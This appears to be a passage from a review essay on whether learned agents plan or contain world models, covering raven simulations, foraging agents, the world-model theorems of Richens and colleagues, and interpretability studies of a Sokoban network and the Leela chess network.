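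With 500 simulated animals, the program reproduced the main results. The ravens did better than the apes, which had practised less and had not learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. The ravens also did almost perfectly when they could use the object straight away. The simulation underestimated how often real ravens chose the stone, perhaps because it started with no knowledge while the birds had a lot of experience with people and objects. In one test, apes had to bring back the right tool but didn't have to use it. Two apes did this only 2 times out of 16, less often than the program predicted, though Lind considers that result hard to interpret.

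A simpler program that learned only from immediate rewards failed completely. An experiment that rules out only the simplest habit model therefore leaves open the possibility that a more complex one explains the behaviour.

The ravens' correct choices also earned food during the tests, so the birds could keep learning from them. Adams and Dickinson had avoided this problem by giving no food in the test. Lind concludes only that associative learning remains a possible explanation, which does not rule out that ravens plan.

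The two sides also mean different things by planning. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about a future beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn tendency. Lind's program meets this definition but fails the stricter standard that Bush and colleagues use, because it never forms and evaluates a sequence of possible actions.

### Foraging agents

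Artificial agents are easier to study than ravens, because researchers can record an agent's every action and every activation in its network. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. It can use up the cows in one place, so it has to move on and come back later. It gets the most reward while its health, food, water and energy are all above half. When it dies, it starts again in a new landscape.

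The agents were recurrent networks with 512 memory units, and they learned model-free over 3 billion steps. But in the main experiments, the researchers also trained them to report their current position relative to their starting point.

The reward scores showed that the agents had learned to survive, but not how, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues traced the agents' paths, as biologists do with animals. In an unfamiliar landscape, a trained agent first made widening loops around its starting point, much as ants and bees do when they search. It then began to travel directly between the feeding places it had found. Agents without memory got stuck moving in small circles and died sooner.

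The researchers analysed 7,978 decisions by five agents to find out how the agents chose where to return. An agent was more likely to go back to a place it had visited recently or where it had seen many cows, with coefficients of about 0.60 and 0.53 in the statistical model. All other factors had coefficients below 0.1, including past encounters with predators, which made a return slightly less likely.

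Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear probes to read an agent's position from its memory units. The probes did better than chance even for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The researchers take this as evidence of implicit planning.

That evidence is weaker than it may look. Anyone who knows a train's position and speed can predict where it will be in a minute, even though the train does not plan. An agent walking towards a place it remembers is predictable in the same way. The researchers defined chance using the average distance that agents travel per step. A stricter comparison would have predicted each agent's future position from its current position and direction.

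Probe accuracy also fell to chance for agents that had not learned to report their position. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that these agents moved much like the others but did worse in large landscapes. The general pattern of loops and return trips therefore doesn't seem to depend on the information the probes decoded. Intervening on that information could have tested this more directly.

In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) say it is very difficult to recognise implicit planning from behaviour alone. An agent heading for food may have planned its route, may be using its memory to decide each step as it comes, or may just be following a simple rule.

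Model-free training doesn't always produce such organised foraging. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes another task, in which a model-free agent wandered about while an agent with a learned world model came close to the best possible strategy.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, also learned model-free, and it seemed to anticipate what its opponents would do. But it had encountered many similar situations in training. If retreating just before an attack had usually led to better results, training would have made it retreat at those moments, whether or not it predicted the attack. This explanation is simpler than planning, but the program's play alone can't show that the explanation is correct.

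### What a behavioural test can rule out

Statisticians call something *identifiable* from a kind of data if enough of that data would determine it. No number of observed choices would distinguish a planner from a table that stores all its choices, so the difference between them is not identifiable from choices. The difference between the planner and the latent-state agent in the two-step task is identifiable in principle. Akam and colleagues told them apart with 100,000 trials, but 200 trials might well not be enough.

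A behavioural test can rule out only the alternatives that somebody has thought of. The original two-step task rules out a learner that simply repeats rewarded choices. Reversing the transitions would expose a reward-as-cue agent, but nobody could see this until someone had imagined such an agent. Testers who suspect that an agent relies on stored values can change a reward, and those who suspect a hidden search can give the agent extra time to think, as researchers have done in Sokoban. Even black-box testers therefore use hypotheses about mechanism to decide what to test.

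A defender of the black-box view can accept this and still say that a distinction no test can detect makes no difference to capability. If the latent-state agent succeeds as often as the planner in every task it could face, we can treat them as equally capable.

That is correct, but only if "no test" means no possible test, not just none of those already run. In the original two-step task, the planner and the simple model-free learner won equally often, so an assessor could easily have judged them equally capable. In the simplified version, the planner's win rate was 5.5 percentage points higher. The defender can fairly point out that this difference showed up in behaviour. But Akam and colleagues knew how both agents worked, and they chose a version of the task in which planning would help.

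## Must a generally capable agent contain a model of its world?

An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain information that predicts the results of its actions, so in that sense it must have a world model. It may not use this information to plan, though, or store it in a form that anyone could read.

In the two-step task, the planner and the latent-state agent were hard to tell apart partly because both had only one goal, collecting rewards. An assessor who can give an agent many goals learns much more from its choices.

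Researchers have long disputed whether intelligent behaviour needs a model. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can sense and react to its surroundings without storing a description of them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept that the success of model-free agents has largely supported Brooks, but they prove a theorem that limits how capable such an agent can become without learning how its world works. An older theorem proves much less, although it seems equivalent.

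### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, study regulators, which respond to events in a system to keep the outcome steady. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how varied they are, as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each event. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another. If the two lead to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator wasn't optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them. This leaves a mapping from events to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They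 conclude that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate it well.

This is a very weak sense of "model", because the mapping may give the same response to every event. A skylight that always stays shut keeps a room dry in any weather. It is an optimal regulator, and no simpler one exists, but it contains no information about the weather. Richens and colleagues make the same objection. Low entropy also doesn't mean a good outcome, since a room that a thermostat always holds at 40 degrees has the lowest possible temperature entropy. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but they consider all such regulators unnecessarily complex.

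Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it senses more. But these beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the skylight as believing that any weather is possible and never changing that belief.

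### Competence at many goals

The theorem by Richens and colleagues starts from competence rather than steadiness. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. It also assumes that the probabilities governing what each action leads to never change.

A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, each specifying states or actions that must occur now, next or eventually. A goal can offer alternatives, such as either repairing a broken machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. For every such goal, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one succeeds at least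 72% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| Probability P | Longest goal n | Shortfall δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
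| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

Longer goals can make up for poor performance. In the fourth row, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, yet the bound is as tight as it is for a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps. In the last row, an error of 0.014 is larger than the probability itself, so even a very good agent might not represent the possibility of a rare accident. If P is exactly 0 or 1, the bound is zero and the estimate is exact.

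### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it chooses. Suppose the left door at the junction is unreliable and leads to room A only 30% of the time, and the agent can always walk back to S. An assessor gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Press button *a*, then go left from S ten times and arrive in A at most k times.
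- Press button *b*, then go left from S ten times and arrive in A more than k times.

The agent can't do both, so the button it presses shows which alternative it chose. The assessor repeats the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | *b* |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | *b* |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | *a* |
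| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | *a* |

A perfect agent switches from *b* to *a* at k = 3, so the assessor estimates P as 3/10. It would switch there only if P were between about 0.26 and 0.36. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the worse alternative if it is at least half as likely as the better one, so it might switch at 2, 3 or 4. More attempts give a more precise estimate but require longer goals. Ten attempts take 21 steps, one for the button and two for each attempt. The assessor can reconstruct the whole environment's rules by repeating this for every state, action and possible result.

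The agent has to press a button before it tries the door, so it can't use the world as its own model in the way Brooks suggests. An agent that could try the door a few times first might do well without knowing anything beforehand. The theorem therefore concerns what an agent must already know to succeed without practice, and it implies little about an agent that learns as it goes.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate goals, which the next state must satisfy, even perfect performance puts no limits on any of the probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal, and its choices would also be perfect in a world where every action had the same effects. In that world, the chance of reaching a given state could be anything from 0 to 1. Such an agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

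### Testing the recovery

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, then gave them either-or goals of different lengths.

| Steps of experience | Mean error, goals of up to 10 steps | Mean error, goals of up to 600 steps |
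|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped most when the agents had plenty of experience, presumably because questioning an agent can't reveal what it hasn't learned. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error was down to 0.031 with goals of up to 200 steps, and longer goals did not reduce it further.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, which suggests that good performance on average may be enough. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent that comes close to the best performance on average over a range of tasks must have a world model.

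But the agents in the experiment were model-based. They estimated the probabilities from their wandering and used those estimates to work out the best choice. The recovery procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can extract a model that is already there. The experiment doesn't test whether model-free training would produce one.

### Agents that guess

The first theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. An agent could instead toss a coin to decide which button to press, then wander at random until it has gone left from S ten times. The chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so it succeeds exactly half the time, whatever P is. The highest possible success rate is 1, so this agent has a δ of at most 0.5 on these goals. For an agent that doesn't randomise, δ = 0.5 and 101 steps guaranteed an error of no more than 0.10, but the coin-tosser meets the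 same standard and has no information about the door.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below 0.5. With N attempts and L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, this gives 0.11 for a perfect agent, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem. With δ = 0.4, it gives 0.18, compared with 0.09. As δ approaches 0.5, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

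Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For ten attempts, each either-or goal in the original proof covers all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. The new proof needs only two sequences at a time, such as one success or m failures in a row. If P is 0.3, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.34, and the probability of four is 0.24. A perfect agent therefore prefers the failures when m is 3 and the single success when m is 4, so P must be between about 0.28 and 0.32.

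The same paper extends the result to agents that can't see which state they are in. Even a completely blind agent could achieve the goals as often as any agent could, by pressing the right button at the start and then moving at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually reach the right place. The goals therefore test whether the agent can bet correctly on the odds, and they need no skill at getting around.

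Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false. The extension also depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world, which an agent can achieve without knowing that it has. If every state looks the same and goals refer only to what the agent sees, the best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody could recover them from that policy.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that observe only their own history, so any information about the world must be in their memory rather than their input.

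### How much must a less general agent know?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that this class of goals "feels unnatural" and that succeeding at it amounts to modelling the individual probabilities. They ask instead what an agent must know to maximise a single reward, the usual task in reinforcement learning.

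They suppose that an observer starts with no idea what the environment is like and then learns which policy is best in it. If the policy has no memory and doesn't randomise, and the reward depends only on the state, the observer gains exactly

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits

of information about the environment. In almost every environment there is one best action in each state, and each combination of actions is equally likely to be the best policy. With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment above, this comes to about 46 bits. Describing that environment in full could take 1,900 independent probabilities, so the best policy provides about one bit for every 41 of them. A specialist can therefore be perfect at its task while its policy says very little about the world, much as Brooks would expect.

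Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the assumption that an agent is equally reliable across all goals. They prove that for an imperfect, deterministic agent that chooses actions based only on the goal and the current state, no fixed δ below 1 holds for goals of every length. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete each of 69 independent stages has less than half the best agent's chance of completing them all.

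This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to goals up to a fixed length. But Richens and colleagues also say that for any δ below 1, the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate if n is large enough. That is true only if δ stays fixed as the goals get longer, and for many agents δ will change with goal length.

Lu and colleagues suggest certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, starting with the steps that success depends on, such as logging in to a website. For a perfect agent and ten attempts, their method has an error of at most 0.045, while the original bound allows up to 0.16. However, the method takes the transition's true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices fit it. It suits an assessor who already knows how the important steps work and wants to find out whether the agent does too.

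### When the environment changes

Everything so far concerns new goals in a fixed world. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that perform nearly as well as possible when the world changes. An agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies what influences what.

*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition. To keep an outcome under control despite disturbances, the agent has to know how the outcome depends on its immediate causes. Those causes can be disturbed too, so the agent also has to know what affects them, and so on back through everything that influences the outcome.

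Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in one environment. Suppose a pump and a warning light always come on together. An agent that only has to switch them on needs to know how likely each action is to do so. It doesn't need to know whether the pump turns on the light or the light's circuit turns on the pump, unless the bulb is removed. An assessor could therefore recover the exact probabilities from an agent's choices and still not know how the agent would cope with a broken part.

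### In the policy, or only deducible from it?

A defender of the black-box view can use the 2025 theorem, because the recovery procedure needs only the agent's answers and works even if the developer keeps the weights secret. The theorem also links knowledge to competence regardless of training, so if model-free training produces a general enough agent, that agent will have a world model as well. Richens and colleagues write that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, but the theorem doesn't rule out model-free training.

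However, the guarantee depends on knowing that the agent is competent, and an assessor can test only some goals. The procedure produces an estimate for incompetent agents too. An agent that always pressed *b* would appear to know that the left door always leads to A. The procedure can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly with it. Richens and colleagues note that a probe might still find that knowledge.

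Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Those who think mechanism matters can cite this limit. The conference version has a different title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result better than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model when it acts.

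Even "contain" may seem too strong. Imagine an agent that answers the questions about the left door from a table with one entry for each k from 0 to 10. The first three entries are *b* and the other eight are *a*. The table doesn't include the figure 30% or calculate any probability. To deduce P, an assessor has to know what the goals mean, assume that the agent is competent and do the arithmetic, much as a locksmith can work out the shape of a lock from its key.

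"Encoded" means more than an observer's interpretation here. If P had been 0.7, a perfect table would have had seven *b*s instead of three, so the number of *b*s records the probability. The skylight, by contrast, would stay shut in any climate. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. If a world model is any information from which someone could predict the results of actions, the table contains one.

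But the table can't use that information for anything else. Suppose the door changes so that it leads to A 70% of the time. A planner that stores P has to correct only that number to answer all eleven questions correctly again, and it can use the same number for every other goal that involves the door. The table has to change four entries for these questions alone, and practising one doesn't correct the others. Richens and colleagues suggest that implicit world models could explain how AI systems manage tasks they never trained on. That explanation would require an agent to be able to apply the information to new goals, and the theorem doesn't show that it can.

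The theorem's proof uses only a small set of goals, so an agent could meet them all with a lookup table. In the 20-state environment there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. With 50 attempts for each, a table of 102,000 button presses would cover every question, and another 400 entries would give the agent a route back to each starting state. An assessor could recover the whole environment from that table, although an agent that used it would never plan. The usual reply, as with Block's lookup table, is that a table covering every goal would be too big, so a competent agent must use something more compact, such as the probabilities themselves. That is a reasonable guess about a real agent, but it goes beyond the theorem.

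## Do networks with no built-in planner learn to plan?

At least one kind of network learns to plan without a built-in planner. After model-free training on Sokoban, it forms plans, drops routes that won't work and acts on what remains. Researchers have traced much of this process to particular weights. In chess, a network playing without search can base its next move on good moves several turns ahead, but there is much less evidence that it compares different lines of play.

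### Why Sokoban is a test of planning

The player in Sokoban can push boxes towards the targets but can't pull them. A box that reaches the outer wall can slide along it but never come away, so if there is no free target along that wall, the agent can't finish the level, though it can keep moving until its time runs out.

The rewards encourage hasty moves. In the standard version, an agent earns 1 for each box it gets onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. Suppose the nearest target is in a corner. An agent that pushes box A there earns 1, but box A can never leave the corner. If that was the only target box B could reach, the agent can no longer finish the level and earn the 10.

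Most experiments use Sokoban levels with four boxes on an 8×8 grid. Computer scientists have proved that the game is at least as hard as 3-SAT on boards of unlimited size.

### Signs of planning in behaviour

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most later work examines. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer has a set of channels, usually 32, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. When the network updates its memory, a square's new numbers depend on the numbers for that square and its neighbours, with the same weights used for every square. Each pass through the layers is called a *tick*, and the version called DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs three ticks before every move.

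The design contains no simulator and no instruction to consider future moves, but it lets information spread from square to square and lets an unfinished result carry over from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, looking for abilities that a planner should have. They preferred this to a definition based on how an agent works inside, and asked what one should say about a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

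One is coping with new situations. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while a system that ran simulations in a learned model solved 84%. DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Earlier researchers had reported a 34% drop for the other system.

A planner should also learn from limited experience. When Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had practised. A smaller version with one layer and one tick did 33.5% worse.

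Finally, a planner should benefit from extra time to compute. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture did not change while they waited, so they received no new information, but DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a separately trained DRC(3,3), which gained 4.7% from waiting six steps and declined slightly beyond 16.

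These results would be surprising from a simple table of habits, but they don't prove that the agent plans. Any compact rule that suits many levels would help it generalise. Waiting might help because the network needs several rounds of computation to settle on an answer, whether or not that answer involves future moves.

### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) agent for all three parts of their definition of planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting under their influence. They expected a planner on a grid to store its plan square by square, so they trained probes to read two things about each square:

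- the direction of the agent's next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished playing the level.

The answer for most squares is "never", so ordinary accuracy is misleading. If 90% of squares are "never", a probe that always gives this answer is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of a separate score between 0 and 1 for each of the five answers. The score for an answer is high only if the probe finds most of the squares where that answer is correct and rarely gives it for other squares. A probe that always answers "never" would score about 0.95 for "never"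 and 0 for the other four answers, an average of only 0.19.

The probes that read the agent's activations did far better than the baseline probes that read the board. Also giving a probe the activations for the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan in the activations for the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, though the plans often had flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route.

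The agent's plans also improved while it waited. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and read its plan after every tick. On average, the plans predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. This explains the benefit of waiting better than behaviour alone could, because it shows what the extra computation was improving.

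There is less evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. It replaced blocked routes with longer ones and sometimes changed which box it would push to which target, but Bush and colleagues present these as examples and did not count how often they occur.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans by changing them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In one set of levels the agent walked the route itself, and in the other it pushed a box along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

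| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe's patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe's patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's patterns worked much better than random patterns of similar size, although the difference for boxes in layer 1 was fairly small. Random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

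The interventions seem to have changed a plan, not just the next action. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. In the examples they show, the plan the probe read afterward also followed the long route, including squares where they hadn't intervened.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more readable plans tended to gain more from waiting. Plan readability and the gain from waiting could both have increased simply because the agent was getting better at Sokoban, so the correlation supports the other evidence but is weak on its own.

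The designed levels were easy, and interventions work less well on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction of a box at thousands of moments in difficult levels, and the agent followed the change 49.3% of the time. Some changes would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, and the agent usually did not follow those. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing such a dead end, the rate rose to 82.5%. For changes to the agent's own planned steps, the equivalent rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The agent's plan therefore seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go, with its own steps following from that. The probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

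### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a loop at the start of a level and returns to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it usually does this to gain time for planning, even though every step slightly reduces its reward.

The researchers recorded 13,702 loops, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was about 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't looping. The score improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 when the agent wasn't looping. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of early loops. The researchers also stopped the agent just before a loop and made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed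 its original path for 30 steps or more.

In another experiment, the researchers trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, standing still replaced much of the looping, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

Waiting prevents hasty pushes. In levels that the agent could solve only after waiting, it got its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. Model-free training taught the agent when to think for longer, though nobody designed it to do so. The habit developed because it led to more reward overall, even though each loop reduced the reward somewhat.

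### How the network builds its plans

Bush and colleagues noticed that plans seemed to grow both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Computer scientists call this *bidirectional search*. With three options at every step and a goal ten steps away, searching forward means checking up to 3^10, or 59,049, sequences. Searching five steps from each end means checking 2 × 3^5, or 486, and looking for a place where two of them meet. The DRC network updates every square at once instead of checking sequences one by one, but growing a route from both ends still roughly halves the number of rounds it needs.

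Bush and colleagues based this conclusion on pictures of developing plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified the weights that produce the plans. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and concluded that 59 of them store planned routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there, so researchers can read the plan without a probe.

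To test this, they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current picture. The agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried random sets of 37 route channels, which reduced success by 41.3%.

The weights between channels extend the routes. In a straight corridor of six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the network starts by marking "push right" on square 1 and on square 5, from which a push would reach the target. One set of weights extends a mark to the next square on the right, and another to the next square on the left. In a simplified version, one update adds squares 2 and 4, and the next adds square 3, which completes the route. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker,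 so the network tends to continue a route straight ahead when it can.

If a wall is on square 4, a push from square 3 is impossible, so the network gives "push right" a negative number on square 3. The weights that normally extend a route backward carry this number to square 2 and then square 1. This removes the whole dead end, and another direction can replace it at the box. When two directions are possible from the same square, each reduces the other's activation until only the stronger remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible for this competition in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

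The weights that extend a route also contain a small piece of a world model, because they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Since the same weights apply on every square, the network can use this fact in levels it has never seen. The theorem by Richens and colleagues left open whether a capable agent stores its knowledge in a reusable form, but this agent clearly does for at least some of the rules.

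The network has separate channels for plans it will need later. If two boxes must pass through the same square in different directions, it can store the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic mechanisms in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. The agents had no access to the web or the earlier results, and on average they recovered 75.8% of the findings by Bush and colleagues. They were better at finding plans with probes than at changing them, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends. This evidence is not fully independent, because Chung also worked on the paper by Bush and colleagues, and the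 agents' underlying models may have encountered that paper during training.

### Whether the Sokoban network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC network doesn't form several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, as a search program would. They found no representation of each plan's value, and the amount of waiting a level required was unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

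The 2025 work makes the network look more like a search program, since it can hold two routes at once and select one. It usually selects the shorter one because shorter routes connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress their rivals. Taufeeque and colleagues could exploit this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Each step reduces the agent's reward, so a shorter route should have a higher value, but they found that the activations don't record how long a route is, and the network doesn't compare routes by calculating their rewards.

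This still counts as planning as defined earlier. The network forms possible courses of action when it has to decide, and rejects some because of what would happen, such as a box hitting a wall. It evaluates them more roughly than a program like AlphaZero does, and its method works only because Sokoban takes place on a grid where each push has a local effect.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero's network without its search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with no internal loop. Like the DRC network, it keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one.

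Jenner and colleagues tested for *look-ahead*, meaning that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A network that looks ahead should have information about the rook move before White moves the knight.

They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple patterns might be enough to solve those, and the ones that Leela itself got wrong. They then tested for look-ahead in three ways.

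The first was an intervention called *activation patching*. For each puzzle, they made a copy with a single detail changed, such as a piece removed. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this made the correct move much less likely, the replaced activations must have held important information.

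In layer 10, the square where the player's second move would land was especially important. Replacing its activations reduced the correct first move's log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also tested the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. Replacing that square's activations reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

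The second test traced how information moves through the network. A transformer's *attention heads* copy information between squares, and a weight for each pair of squares determines how much they copy. One head in layer 12 often copies information from the destination of the player's second move to the destination of the first, where the network uses it to choose a move. Jenner and colleagues set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

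Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In each puzzle, the researchers picked out the heads for the piece that would make the player's second move and blocked them from carrying information away from that move's square. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. The network therefore seems to use both the future move and what the piece could do after making it.

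For the third test, they trained a probe to predict the player's second move from Leela's activations in a puzzle's starting position. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They tested it only on puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it would probably do worse in ordinary positions.

The interventions show that information on the same squares affects the network's choice of move, so the network probably uses what the probe detected.

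### How far ahead the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles and found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move. Both papers count each side's turn as one move, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. Probes predicted the seventh move's destination poorly, but better than they did on a random network, and Cruz thinks this move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

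The mechanism also depends on the type of position. The layer 12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. Puzzles with this pattern made up 83% of the set that Jenner and colleagues used, compared with 47% before filtering. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The layer 12 head is also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer seems to play a similar role in puzzles that don't.

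These differences could mean that Leela has learned many specialised patterns instead of one general method. But the layer 12 head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five, so it isn't tied to one distance into the future. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether Leela truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

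Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves a probability of about a half each. Disturbing a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This shows that Leela uses later moves from both lines, but not how it decides between them. Comparing the lines would have this effect, but so would anything that weakens one move, because the two probabilities add up to about 1.

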